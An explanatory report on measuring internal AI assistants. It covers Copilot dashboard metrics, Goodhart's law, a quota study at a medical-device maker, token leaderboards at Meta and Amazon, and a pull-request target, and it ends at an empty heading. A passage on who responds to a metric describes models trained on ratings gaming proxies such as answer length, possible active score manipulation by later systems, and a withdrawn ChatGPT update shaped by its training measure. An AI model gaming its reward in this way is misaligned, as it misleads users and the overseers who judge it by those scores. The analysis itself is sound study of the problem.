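# Choosing success metrics for internal AI assistants, and what happens when the metric becomes the goal

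## What organisations measure, and why a measure can fail as a target

An internal AI assistant is an AI tool that an organisation provides to its own staff. Some organisations buy one, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. Others build their own on top of a language model. Staff use these tools to draft emails, summarise meetings, search company files, write code and ask questions they would otherwise have taken to a colleague or help desk.

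Several groups want numbers about the assistant for different reasons. The product team, which chooses or builds the tool and adjusts it, needs to know which features work. Managers want to know whether their people use it and whether the work has improved. The finance department pays for the licences and has to decide whether to renew them. Security staff worry that confidential data might leak and that the assistant might help a malicious employee.

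Most of what these groups want to know is hard to observe, so they look at a dashboard, usually with some mix of five numbers. *Active users* are the people who used the assistant at least once in a given period. A *satisfaction score* summarises users' ratings, such as thumbs up or down, a survey scale or willingness to recommend the tool. *Time saved* is an estimate in hours, based either on asking staff or on multiplying their actions by an assumed number of minutes per action. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that the assistant declines. If the assistant takes questions before they reach a help desk, the organisation may also count *questions settled without a human*, meaning those that never become a ticket or a call.

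### Microsoft's Copilot dashboard and its gaps

The Microsoft Copilot Dashboard is a useful example because Microsoft publishes the definitions of its metrics. The company sorts them into readiness, adoption, impact and sentiment, and intends the dashboard for organisational leaders, technology decision-makers and managers. In organisations with at least 2,500 users and one main reporting line, leaders in the top three levels with a large part of the staff under them get access automatically, though they are often the people furthest from the work.

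On this dashboard, an active user is an employee who has taken at least one intentional action with Copilot in the previous 28 days. Heather Poulsen (2024), a community manager at Microsoft, explained to a customer that selecting the Copilot icon in Word, which opens the chat pane, does not count as an intentional action. A summary that Copilot generates automatically counts only if the user looks at it, for example by expanding it. IT administrators have a separate usage report, in which Microsoft divides the number of active users by the number of licence holders to get an "active users rate" over 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. An employee who enters a single prompt in 180 days counts as active over the longest of these periods.

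The count leaves out what the user wanted and what happened to the answer. Microsoft similarly said in its March 2025 documentation that a related metric, actions per user, covered only the initial prompt and not later steps such as copying a meeting summary or inserting drafted text into an email. A draft that the employee deleted immediately therefore counted the same as one that went to a client.

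Finer measures track habit. Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments*, a guide for analysts, sets out five tiers: power users, habitual users, novice users, low users and non-users. A habitual user has used Copilot in any way in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. A power user meets the same condition and also averages at least fifteen actions a week. Microsoft bases the window on research that put the average time to form a habit at 66 days, and it allows three weeks' slack for holidays and other breaks. The design suits its purpose of finding people who will not drift back to working without the tool. Still, one prompt in each of nine weeks is enough to make someone a habitual user. The guide calls the two upper tiers a "success measure", recommends the tiers for goal-setting, and reserves the label "Full Integration" for organisations where at least 60% of users are power users. Microsoft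 (2026) added power user insights to the dashboard in August 2026. Its roadmap entry for the feature gives no thresholds, so the dashboard may or may not use the same ones.

Microsoft's *AI adoption category in Adoption Score* describes a related score with a built-in target of 12 days' use in 28, or three days a week. The score divides the number of days each licence holder used Copilot in the past 28 by 12, and averages the results on a scale to 100. Eight days give a user about 67 points, and an organisation whose licence holders average six days scores 50. Administrators see the score next to the average for similar organisations, along with actions they can take to "boost your score". They can also send notifications in Teams or Windows to licence holders who have not tried certain features. The threshold is three days a week because people who reach it tend to become long-term users.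 Retention obviously matters to a seller of licences, but an employer also needs a reason to think that continued use improves work, and the threshold does not provide one.

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) compares an employee who samples an assistant twice a week with one whose work it has restructured. Both count equally as active users. Young is a consultant offering an alternative scheme and has tested its thresholds only on synthetic data, but the comparison doesn't depend on the scheme. Young also cites a finding by ActivTrak, a workforce-monitoring company, that 82% of AI users keep up their use from quarter to quarter, while only about 2% reach a level that is consistently part of their workflow. The 2% depends on ActivTrak's threshold for that level, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

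The satisfaction rate on the Copilot dashboard is the number of thumbs-up reactions divided by all reactions over 28 days. Microsoft shows it only when there are at least 30 reactions from at least five people, so five people in a department of 500 could produce the whole figure. The rate leaves out everyone who read an answer without reacting, and any problem the user could not see at the time, such as a wrong number in a summary that is discovered a month later. The dashboard can also display survey results, for which Microsoft recommends four statements, including "Using Copilot allows me to complete tasks faster". All four are favourable to Copilot, and none covers mistakes it introduced or extra work it made for other people.

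Time saved appears under the name "Copilot assisted hours", and here the arithmetic deserves a closer look. Microsoft adds up three parts:

assisted hours = meeting hours summarised or recapped + 0.1 × search and summary actions + 0.1 × creation actions

The factor of 0.1 equals six minutes per action. For searches and summaries, it comes from a study of 163 knowledge workers who looked up information across files, emails and calendars. For creation, it comes from a study of 147 who drafted a blog post, and the same figure is also used for email coaching, Excel formulas and new slides. If 1,000 employees each take fifteen such actions a week for four weeks, the total is 60,000 actions, or 6,000 assisted hours. At the default rate of $72 an hour, the dashboard shows a value of $432,000, whether or not anyone used the drafts. Microsoft gives "How do you feel today, Copilot?" as an example of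 a work-chat prompt, and by the published rules it would also count as six minutes of assistance. Opening the recap of a one-hour meeting adds a full hour, even for someone who attended the meeting.

Microsoft calls these figures broad approximations and warns that Copilot is unlikely to be the only cause of any change on the dashboard. It also reports that a fault led it to underestimate assisted hours from September to early November 2025, so a dip in those months may not reflect a real decline. Even with these warnings, readers could mistake the dashboard's figures for separate pieces of evidence. Assisted hours are mostly the usage figures multiplied by a constant, so they cannot confirm that the usage was worthwhile.

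Refusals fall outside the dashboard's four categories. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives a standard definition of the refusal rate as rejected queries divided by all queries. The non-profit Partnership on AI submitted the entry, and the OECD does not vet it. The formula doesn't account for whether a query should have been rejected. An assistant that declines 3% of requests may be turning away harmless questions from the legal department, helping with things it should decline, or both. The entry recommends pairing the rate with other measures, such as rates of harm, and breaking it down by type of request.

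The number of questions settled without a human has the same weakness. An employee who gives up or asks a colleague instead can look the same in the log as one who got the right answer, and one who acts on a wrong answer looks like a success. Microsoft offers a report with sessions, satisfaction scores and success rates for assistants that customers build with Copilot Studio. Anyone using such a success rate needs to know who or what decided that a session had succeeded.

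### From measure to target

Gaps of this kind do limited damage while people only look at the numbers, but they do more when somebody has to improve them. The *outcome* is what the organisation wants from the tool, such as better work done without harm. A *proxy* is a quantity people measure in place of an outcome that is hard to measure. A *target* is a metric value that people or systems are rewarded for reaching. The reward can be money or a good performance review. For a model in training, it is an adjustment that makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

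The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 conference paper on British monetary policy. Statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy had broken down in several countries, and the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart wrote, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the blunter version that most people now know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart himself claimed only a tendency, which can be weak or strong.

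Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from work on evaluating public programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor. This distortion of the processes themselves goes beyond Goodhart's law. An employer that sets a usage target may end up with a misleading chart and with staff who spend part of the day on pointless prompts.

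Neither law explains how the failure comes about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. A regulator, which here could be a manager or a product team, cares about a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold *c* on *M*. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection pressure makes the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* collapse.

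**Regressional** failure needs nothing more than an imperfect metric. If *M* is *G* plus random error, then choosing high values of *M* also means choosing large errors. A company that picks out the employees who report the most time saved will get some who save a lot of time and some who overestimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and considers this the easiest of the four to beat, since Bayesian statistics gives a correction. Take an invented case in which employees truly save 30 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and their reports contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 20, both normally distributed. The best estimate for somebody who reports 80 minutes is then

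30 + 10² / (10² + 20²) × (80 − 30) = 40 minutes.

The reported hours saved are twice the likely true figure, but people who report more hours still save more than people who report fewer, so the metric keeps some value. Whether it does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top scores. This could well happen with self-reported hours, because a few wild guesses are enough to fill the top of the list.

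**Extremal** failure happens when pressure pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship does not hold. Among staff who send five prompts a day, more prompts may go with more finished work, but the same may not be true of someone who sends two hundred. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The regulator may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of observations, or the world may work differently beyond some point, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Microsoft's figure of six minutes saved per action risks the first problem, since a fifth rewrite of the same paragraph is unlikely to save as much time as a first draft. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as the pressure rises.

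**Causal** failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. If curious and capable employees both use the assistant a lot and do good work, a daily reminder to everyone else will raise use without making anyone more capable. The correlation between use and good work was real, but it didn't show that raising use would improve the work. Manheim and Garrabrant list several ways this can happen. The simplest is setting the metric directly, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them more.

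**Adversarial** failure involves other people or systems with goals of their own. An employee whose review depends on how many days they use the assistant can greet it each morning and otherwise work as before. When an incentive produces this failure, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect", after a supposed episode in colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In another variety, the regulator offers no incentive, but someone who knows which metric the regulator will use acts on that metric in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variety the closest to Campbell's law. Real cases seldom involve only one of the four mechanisms.

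### Who or what responds

Selecting on a metric can cause regressional and extremal failure even if nobody changes their behaviour. In most organisations, though, something does change in response to a target, and the remedy depends on what changes.

Staff who use the tool can change how they use it or what they report to meet a target. They can look up how an active user is defined, and any effort they put into the target takes time from work that isn't measured. People tire of writing pointless prompts, which limits how much they do this, and a manager can also ask them what they are doing.

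The team that tunes the assistant can affect the metric in other ways. It chooses default settings, writes the standing instructions, decides which version to release and sets the guardrails, which are the rules, filters or trained behaviours that stop the assistant from giving harmful help. The metric can go wrong even if nobody on the team is cynical. If the team compares twenty versions and keeps the one with the best ratings, that selection is enough to cause regressional failure. If its target is a low refusal rate, it can meet the target by loosening a filter, and most users will notice only that the assistant has become more willing to help.

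The model itself is the third party that can respond to a metric, when developers train it on a signal such as users' ratings. Training shifts the model towards whatever earned a high score, including features that merely accompany quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the length of answers as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model (a second model that scores answers in place of people) may learn to favour length, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no better. This can happen without any intention on the model's part. The paper describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their scores actively. It says later systems could plausibly do so, and warns against extrapolating its results to that situation.

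Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI because they argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more optimising power goes into the proxy. A training run can exploit a flaw in a rating far more thoroughly than a few hundred employees with a quota. Explaining what the rating was for might work with employees, but it does not change the signal a model trains on. An organisation that buys a finished assistant will mostly have to watch for these effects in its staff and its own product team, while one that trains a model on its users' clicks must also watch the model. Staff respond to query quotas and leaderboards of tokens, the units of text by which companies meter AI use. In the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the model responded to the measure used in its training, and the people who decided to release it had their own dashboards.

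## Usage targets: a query quota at a medical-device company and token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

A count of queries leaves out what people typed, so it mixes real use with padding. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could separate the two at one company because they had the full text and time of every query its staff sent to an internal assistant over ten months. During that period, the company imposed a quota and then halved it.

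### The quota and the response

The company, which the paper gives the pseudonym MedTech Corp, makes medical devices in China. It built its assistant on DeepSeek's language models and trained it further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. On 1 March 2025 it opened the tool to about 5,000 staff outside production, in sales, research and development, technical support and administration. These staff regularly look up product and customer information, so the tool had obvious uses. For example, Gong and colleagues say a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could put together a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But only 14.8% of the staff had sent at least one query by the end of the month.

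On 31 March the chief executive's office began requiring everyone in the group to send the AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, which is nine or ten every working day. Employees who missed the quota got a formal warning the first time, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share of staff who had ever used the tool then rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. Gong and colleagues present these figures only as description, because the quota took effect everywhere at once and left them no comparison group. Still, the quota seems the most likely cause of the jump in April, when first-time users made up 31.2% of all staff, twice the figure for the launch month. Some staff would surely have tried a new tool in its second month anyway. After three months under the quota, about two in five staff had still not sent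 a query.

Most employees who did use the assistant sent the number of queries the rule required and stopped. In the months when an employee used the tool, the total was exactly 200 in 12% of cases and no more than 220 in 95%. Use also rose late in the month, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half to 7–8% on each of the last few days. Employees asking ordinary work questions would have no reason to send more of them before a deadline and stop at a round number.

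### Telling work from padding

To find out what the queries contained, Gong and colleagues applied two tests. They called a query repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee in the same month. For relevance they used an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades or classifies an assistant's conversations. The judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, put each query into one of three categories:

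- clearly work-related, such as a question about safety requirements for a medical device
- generic or weakly work-related, such as help with a spreadsheet
- personal or off-task, such as whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish

The judge received the query and the employee's position, branch and department. It did not receive the date, the target in force or the employee's sales, so it could not directly favour one period over another. The main analysis counts a query as low quality if it is repeated or off-task, and as high quality otherwise.

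Three people then labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries by the same scheme. The judge's agreement with their majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.872 on a similar measure. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, especially the two work-related ones. The main results combine those two, so confusing them has little effect on those results.

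Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. This figure more likely understates the padding than overstates it, because the tests are lenient. A repeated question counts as new if one word is changed. The judge's instructions also treat a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so an employee who typed the names of 200 different products would have had no queries flagged. Some repeats are not padding, however, since people sometimes repeat a question hoping for a better answer. Gong and colleagues reply that repetition clustered near the monthly deadline and fell when the target fell, although the assistant stayed the same.

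### What disappeared when the company halved the target

After three months, branches reported that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to complete. Headquarters lowered the requirement to 100 in July 2025, without looking at the usage data or the text of any queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches took the memo as binding and told their staff, while others read it as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, 8 switched between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year.

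This muddle is what makes the study informative. From July onwards, people with the same employer and the same assistant were working under different targets, and Gong and colleagues could compare how their behaviour changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average in one branch falls from 100 queries in June to 60 in July, when the branch lowers its target. In a branch that keeps the old target, it falls from 100 to 90, perhaps because of summer holidays. The estimated effect of the lower target is the difference between the two changes:

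(60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30 queries.

The paper does the same for all branches and months at once, with the equation

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × *LowerTarget*ⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

*Y* is the outcome, such as the number of queries, for employee *i* in branch *j* in month *t*. The term α is each employee's usual level, λ is whatever affects the whole company in a given month, and ε is the remaining variation. *LowerTarget* is 1 if the branch has switched and 0 if it has not, so β is the effect of switching. The method gives the right answer if the branches that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend as those that had not.

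Switching reduced the average by 28.7 queries per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries fell by 26.0, about 90% of the decline. New, work-related queries fell by 2.7, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of 7, so a moderate loss remains possible.

Simple comparisons of behaviour under the two targets support the same conclusion. Under the lower target, repeated and off-task queries made up 18% of the total, and the end-of-month rush weakened. Employees still bunched at the target, with 11% of active months ending on exactly 100 queries, but in 25% of active months the employee exceeded it by more than a tenth, compared with 5% before. The number of queries with the judge's top relevance score, given to questions about a specific task with a specific product and customer or data set, also rose by 11.5 per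 employee a month.

Work-related queries changed little on average, but they rose in one group of employees and fell in the other. The table shows employees who had sent 180–220 queries in at least one month under the old target separately from everyone else.

| Estimated change in queries per month | All | Repeated or off-task | New and work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
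| Staff who had been close to 200 | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| Other staff | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |

People who had been filling the quota made 20 fewer queries a month that the judge considered proper work. Some of these may have been useful, but others were probably padding that looked enough like work to pass the lenient tests. The rest of the staff asked more work questions than before, though it isn't clear why a lower quota would have that effect on people who weren't meeting the higher one. Groups defined by past behaviour can also drift towards the average without any intervention, so the results for each group are less reliable than the overall result.

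Employees who had tried the assistant in March, before anyone required it, presumably had the most real interest in the tool, but the quota led them to pad their counts too. After the switch, they made about 53 fewer queries a month, and 38 of the queries they dropped were repeated or off-task.

### How far to trust the estimates

The branches that switched were not chosen at random. In the months before July, their employees averaged 88 queries a month, against 67 in the branches that never switched. That difference could be due to chance, but a comparison of 27 branches with 15 could miss a fairly large real difference. Steady differences of this kind don't bias the result, because the method compares each employee with their own earlier behaviour. Other changes made at the same time as the switch could bias it. For example, a branch manager who acted on the memo promptly may have been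 reorganising other things that month.

Gong and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Usage in the two groups of branches followed similar trends before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier usage predicted when it switched. They also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times. The effects estimated from the shuffled dates centred on zero, and the real estimates lay far out in the tails of that distribution. A different estimator, designed for changes that reach groups at different times, gave similar numbers. The headline result was weaker when they allowed each branch its own underlying trend. The fall in work-related queries grew from 2.7 to 8.7 a month, which is marginally significant, and the share of the decline due to repeated and off-task queries dropped from 90% to 73%.

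The study measures output only by sales, using data on just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. In branches that lowered the target, monthly sales rose by about 7% relative to branches that did not, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 15%. The result holds when Gong and colleagues leave out any one branch.

A rise is plausible, since time spent on pointless queries is time away from customers, but its size is hard to explain. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Salespeople sent 28 fewer such queries a month after the switch, which would predict a 0.7% rise in sales, a tenth of the estimate. The time saved was also small. Salespeople sent 30 fewer queries in all, which at two minutes each frees one hour in a working month. The rush to meet the quota may have hurt sales more than these figures imply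 if it came just as people were trying to close deals. Gong and colleagues mention this possibility, along with time saved and better use of the tool, but say they cannot separate the three with their data. The study is fairly good evidence that cutting the quota did not hurt sales, but weaker evidence that an employer could expect a rise of anything like 7%.

The study also does not show whether employees used the answers they received, or what would have happened if the company had dropped the quota.

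### Claudeonomics at Meta

Nearly all the MedTech employees who reached the quota of 200 queries stopped there, but a ranking has no target at which employees can stop. By early 2026 several large technology companies had rankings of staff by the number of tokens they used, and people had begun to call running up that number *tokenmaxxing*. These companies also gave their engineers agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can keep using tokens for hours after its user has gone home, so engineers could run up their totals without the tedium of writing pointless prompts by hand.

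One Meta employee built the company's best-known ranking and named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026) described it in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be...*, drawing on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The dashboard added up the tokens used by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In one 30-day period, the total passed 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens would have cost Meta $1.4 million.

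The total bill is much less certain. At the same price, it would be about $300 million for the 30 days. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, calculated $900 million from Anthropic's list prices, but guessed that discounts might bring the real figure closer to $100 million. Neither calculation measures how much of the use was waste.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many developers were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that the top-ranked users produced throwaway work. Colleagues could see this because the prompts were visible within the company. One developer also blamed some service outages on careless AI-generated code. A long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage as training data for its next coding model, but admitted that nobody had said so.

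Meta gave a different explanation. The dashboard went down two days after The Information's report. A notice in its place described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and attributed the closure to its data being shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down "at their discretion" and that the company "did not request this action". Neither statement mentions waste. Meta kept a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

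Employees earned no money directly from the ranking. But in 2025 Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January 2026 the company changed its review system to offer its highest performers bonuses of 200% or more. Employees could therefore reasonably suspect that a high token count would help in their reviews, whatever the dashboard's creator intended.

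### KiroRank at Amazon

Amazon's KiroRank was also an informal project by employees. It scored people on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* relays a Financial Times report that some staff had agents do pointless tasks to climb the ranking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, one of the tools they used was MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code and act in the messaging program Slack.

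Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Some staff admitted to 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated. One said they did it after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. If this account is right, the leaderboard only added to pressure that already came from managers, and closing it would not remove that pressure.

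Amazon closed KiroRank in May 2026 and has given more than one reason. Its official announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI, 404 Media reports. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, a spokesperson called it an informal initiative that "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that people had built it with good intentions but that it had created extra costs, and asked them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and expense.

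There is no public figure for how much of the recorded use at Meta or Amazon was padding. The people who described the padding were mostly anonymous and chose to talk to reporters, so they may not be typical. MedTech's 31% isn't a reliable estimate for either company, because it comes from a chat tool with a fixed quota and a fine.

Token counts also affect people who have no interest in winning. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they only wanted to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the assistant questions that the documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long, and had it build prototypes of features only to throw them away. An engineer at Salesforce said that a small program on the screen showed each developer's spending and the company's expected minimum, which had recently been $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another.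 Developers could look up what their colleagues spent, and many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. This resembles the bunching at MedTech, but it is worse because the average keeps rising if everybody tries to be a little above it.

### What Amazon measures now

Amazon kept usage targets when it closed KiroRank. It wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, a target that a developer can meet with very little use. It has replaced raw token counts with a measure called "normalized deployments". The Decoder describes this as AI-generated code that is actually useful. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. The first description implies a count of code and the second a count of people. The measure could be much better than a token count or hardly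 better at all, depending on who decides what is useful, which neither description specifies.

Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a vice president at Amazon's cloud division, told CNBC the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to software in use. Feature velocity is closer than token use to what Amazon wants from its engineers, though counts of code and releases can also go wrong as targets.

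In September 2026 Amazon circulated new guidance for its software engineers and their managers, and on 27 October it published the text. Amazon concedes in the guidance that it has in some cases relied on token use, adoption of AI tools, and counts of code changes and reviews, because long-term results come late and are hard to attribute. "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are," it writes. It warns that treating them as targets can raise costs and make software more complicated, and it describes tokenmaxxing as contrary to Frugality, one of its official leadership principles.

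In the guidance, Amazon nevertheless keeps the metrics. It says they have correlated well with the outputs that matter, and it expects this to continue for some time. It claims that the teams that have adopted AI the most are delivering more, while those that are not adopting it or raising their output are "falling behind". It therefore considers it appropriate for engineers to use the metrics "with care and judgement" when they think about their careers and their organisation's performance.

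Tilo's account of the guidance gives no figures for this correlation, and even a strong one would not settle the matter. If it exists only because capable teams adopt new tools early, pushing other teams to use more tokens would be an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal failure. The correlation may also have formed when many people were using AI for its own sake and many others because it helped, and it could weaken as more of them learn which numbers their managers read. The guidance does not say whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions, but an engineer who reads that low adopters are falling behind and that the numbers affect careers may well assume they do.

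The guidance's practical advice is better than its defence of the metrics. Managers should look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI use and find out why they are not using it effectively. They should also look at teams around the 90th percentile and check whether heavy use has brought matching gains in delivery. Managers would then use the metric to decide where to investigate, and high use would no longer earn automatic praise. Engineers whose work does not benefit from the current tools should document the reasons, which the guidance calls "a finding, not a failing". This lets people explain low use honestly instead of padding their numbers, provided their managers accept the explanation. However, some teams will always rank in the bottom tenth, and a team with a good explanation may have to repeat it every quarter.

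### Bills and budgets

The cost of tokens probably did as much as any worry about metrics to turn companies against tokenmaxxing. Uber's chief technology officer revealed that by April the company had spent its entire 2026 budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, though some later reports describe this as its whole AI budget. When asked to justify higher spending by better features for customers, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said, "That link is not there yet." In June Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*.

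Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* notes that Uber had an internal leaderboard too, but the overspending does not show that its staff were padding their use. Agents consume far more tokens than chat does, and companies were finding the cost of a task hard to predict. A budget can run out because people waste tokens, because they find good uses for them, or because whoever set it relied on the previous year's usage. Macdonald's difficulty was that the company could not tell which of these had happened, and a token count could not have helped because it rises in all three cases.

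Microsoft has also moved from encouraging use to limiting it. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) reports that each Microsoft division has had a token budget since July, that employees can see their own spending, and that the default model is now cheaper. Amazon has set no cap. A cap removes the reward for running up tokens, but it treats an expensive task that is worth the money the same as a pointless one.

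### The case for pushing people to use the tool

Some executives defended the rankings even though they knew about the padding. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told The Wall Street Journal that adoption was "existential" for the firm. One Writer employee had used nearly 11 billion tokens in March 2026, at a cost of more than $50,000. Habib acknowledged that people could manipulate the metric and that some of the use was worthless, but she considered this acceptable. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, also called the metric imperfect but valued it for making adoption a game. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". None of this is strong evidence for the rankings, because Writer and Sequoia profit when companies use more AI and Bosworth's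 estimate concerns one exceptional engineer.

A better argument for usage targets is that most people will not try something new without an incentive to change their habits. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made this point to Roytburg, although he found Amazon's situation unhealthy. At MedTech, a useful tool was available to everyone for a month and about 85% ignored it. Three months after the company introduced the quota, the number of people who had tried the tool had quadrupled. The padding doesn't show that all usage targets are foolish, because these people might not otherwise have found out whether the tool helped them.

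The MedTech results do not support a quota as high as 200. A person needs only a few queries to try a tool, and much of the padding came from the extra queries needed to reach 200. When branches moved to a quota of 100, first-time use did not fall. It rose briefly around the time of the switch, perhaps because some people who had thought 200 was impossible found 100 worth attempting. Gong and colleagues say that they have not found the best target, and that one set too low might fail to get people past the effort of learning. Their data cover only these two quotas, and at 100, 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task.

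Shopify, the e-commerce company, has tried to encourage AI use without turning it into a contest. It had a token leaderboard in 2025, which Gergely believes was the first. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, says the company has since renamed it a usage dashboard so that people would stop competing for the top. Thawar talks to the heaviest users about what they are doing, which makes it embarrassing as well as pointless to inflate usage. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off access until that person confirms the jump was deliberate. This has caught agents running out of control and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar has also found it more informative to look at who has the highest cost per token than at who uses the most tokens, because the people with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. This account comes from Thawar, who is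 responsible for the system, and Shopify has published nothing like MedTech's query logs to check it against.

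## Counting code: output measures for coding assistants

If staff can inflate a usage count without doing more work, an employer might do better to count what they produce. Software is a good place to try this because programmers' tools log almost every step. A developer saves changes as a *commit*, then opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. The team periodically packages the merged code as a *release* that people can install. An employer can count any of these, and one company made the number of merged pull requests an official target.

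### A mandate to double output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It sells customer-support software to other businesses, has several hundred engineers, and set no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

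In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. On the company's own metric, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers' idle months, the ratio was 2.31. The company therefore met its target in the tenth month.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. The paper uses the same kind of comparison as the MedTech study, centered on the month each developer started using AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling was part of a company-wide rise that the method cannot attribute to individual developers' use of AI.

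Even the figure of 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and the most productive ones may use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14% and 18%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

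There is little sign that developers met the target by splitting one change into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes also grew faster than those for routine maintenance.

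These checks make deliberate splitting unlikely, but they can't show that the extra code was useful. AI tools tend to write longer code than people do, so a longer pull request may not contain more work. The sorting into features and fixes relied mainly on titles, which the AI tools often write. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but He and colleagues did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

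### What flat merge and revert rates leave out

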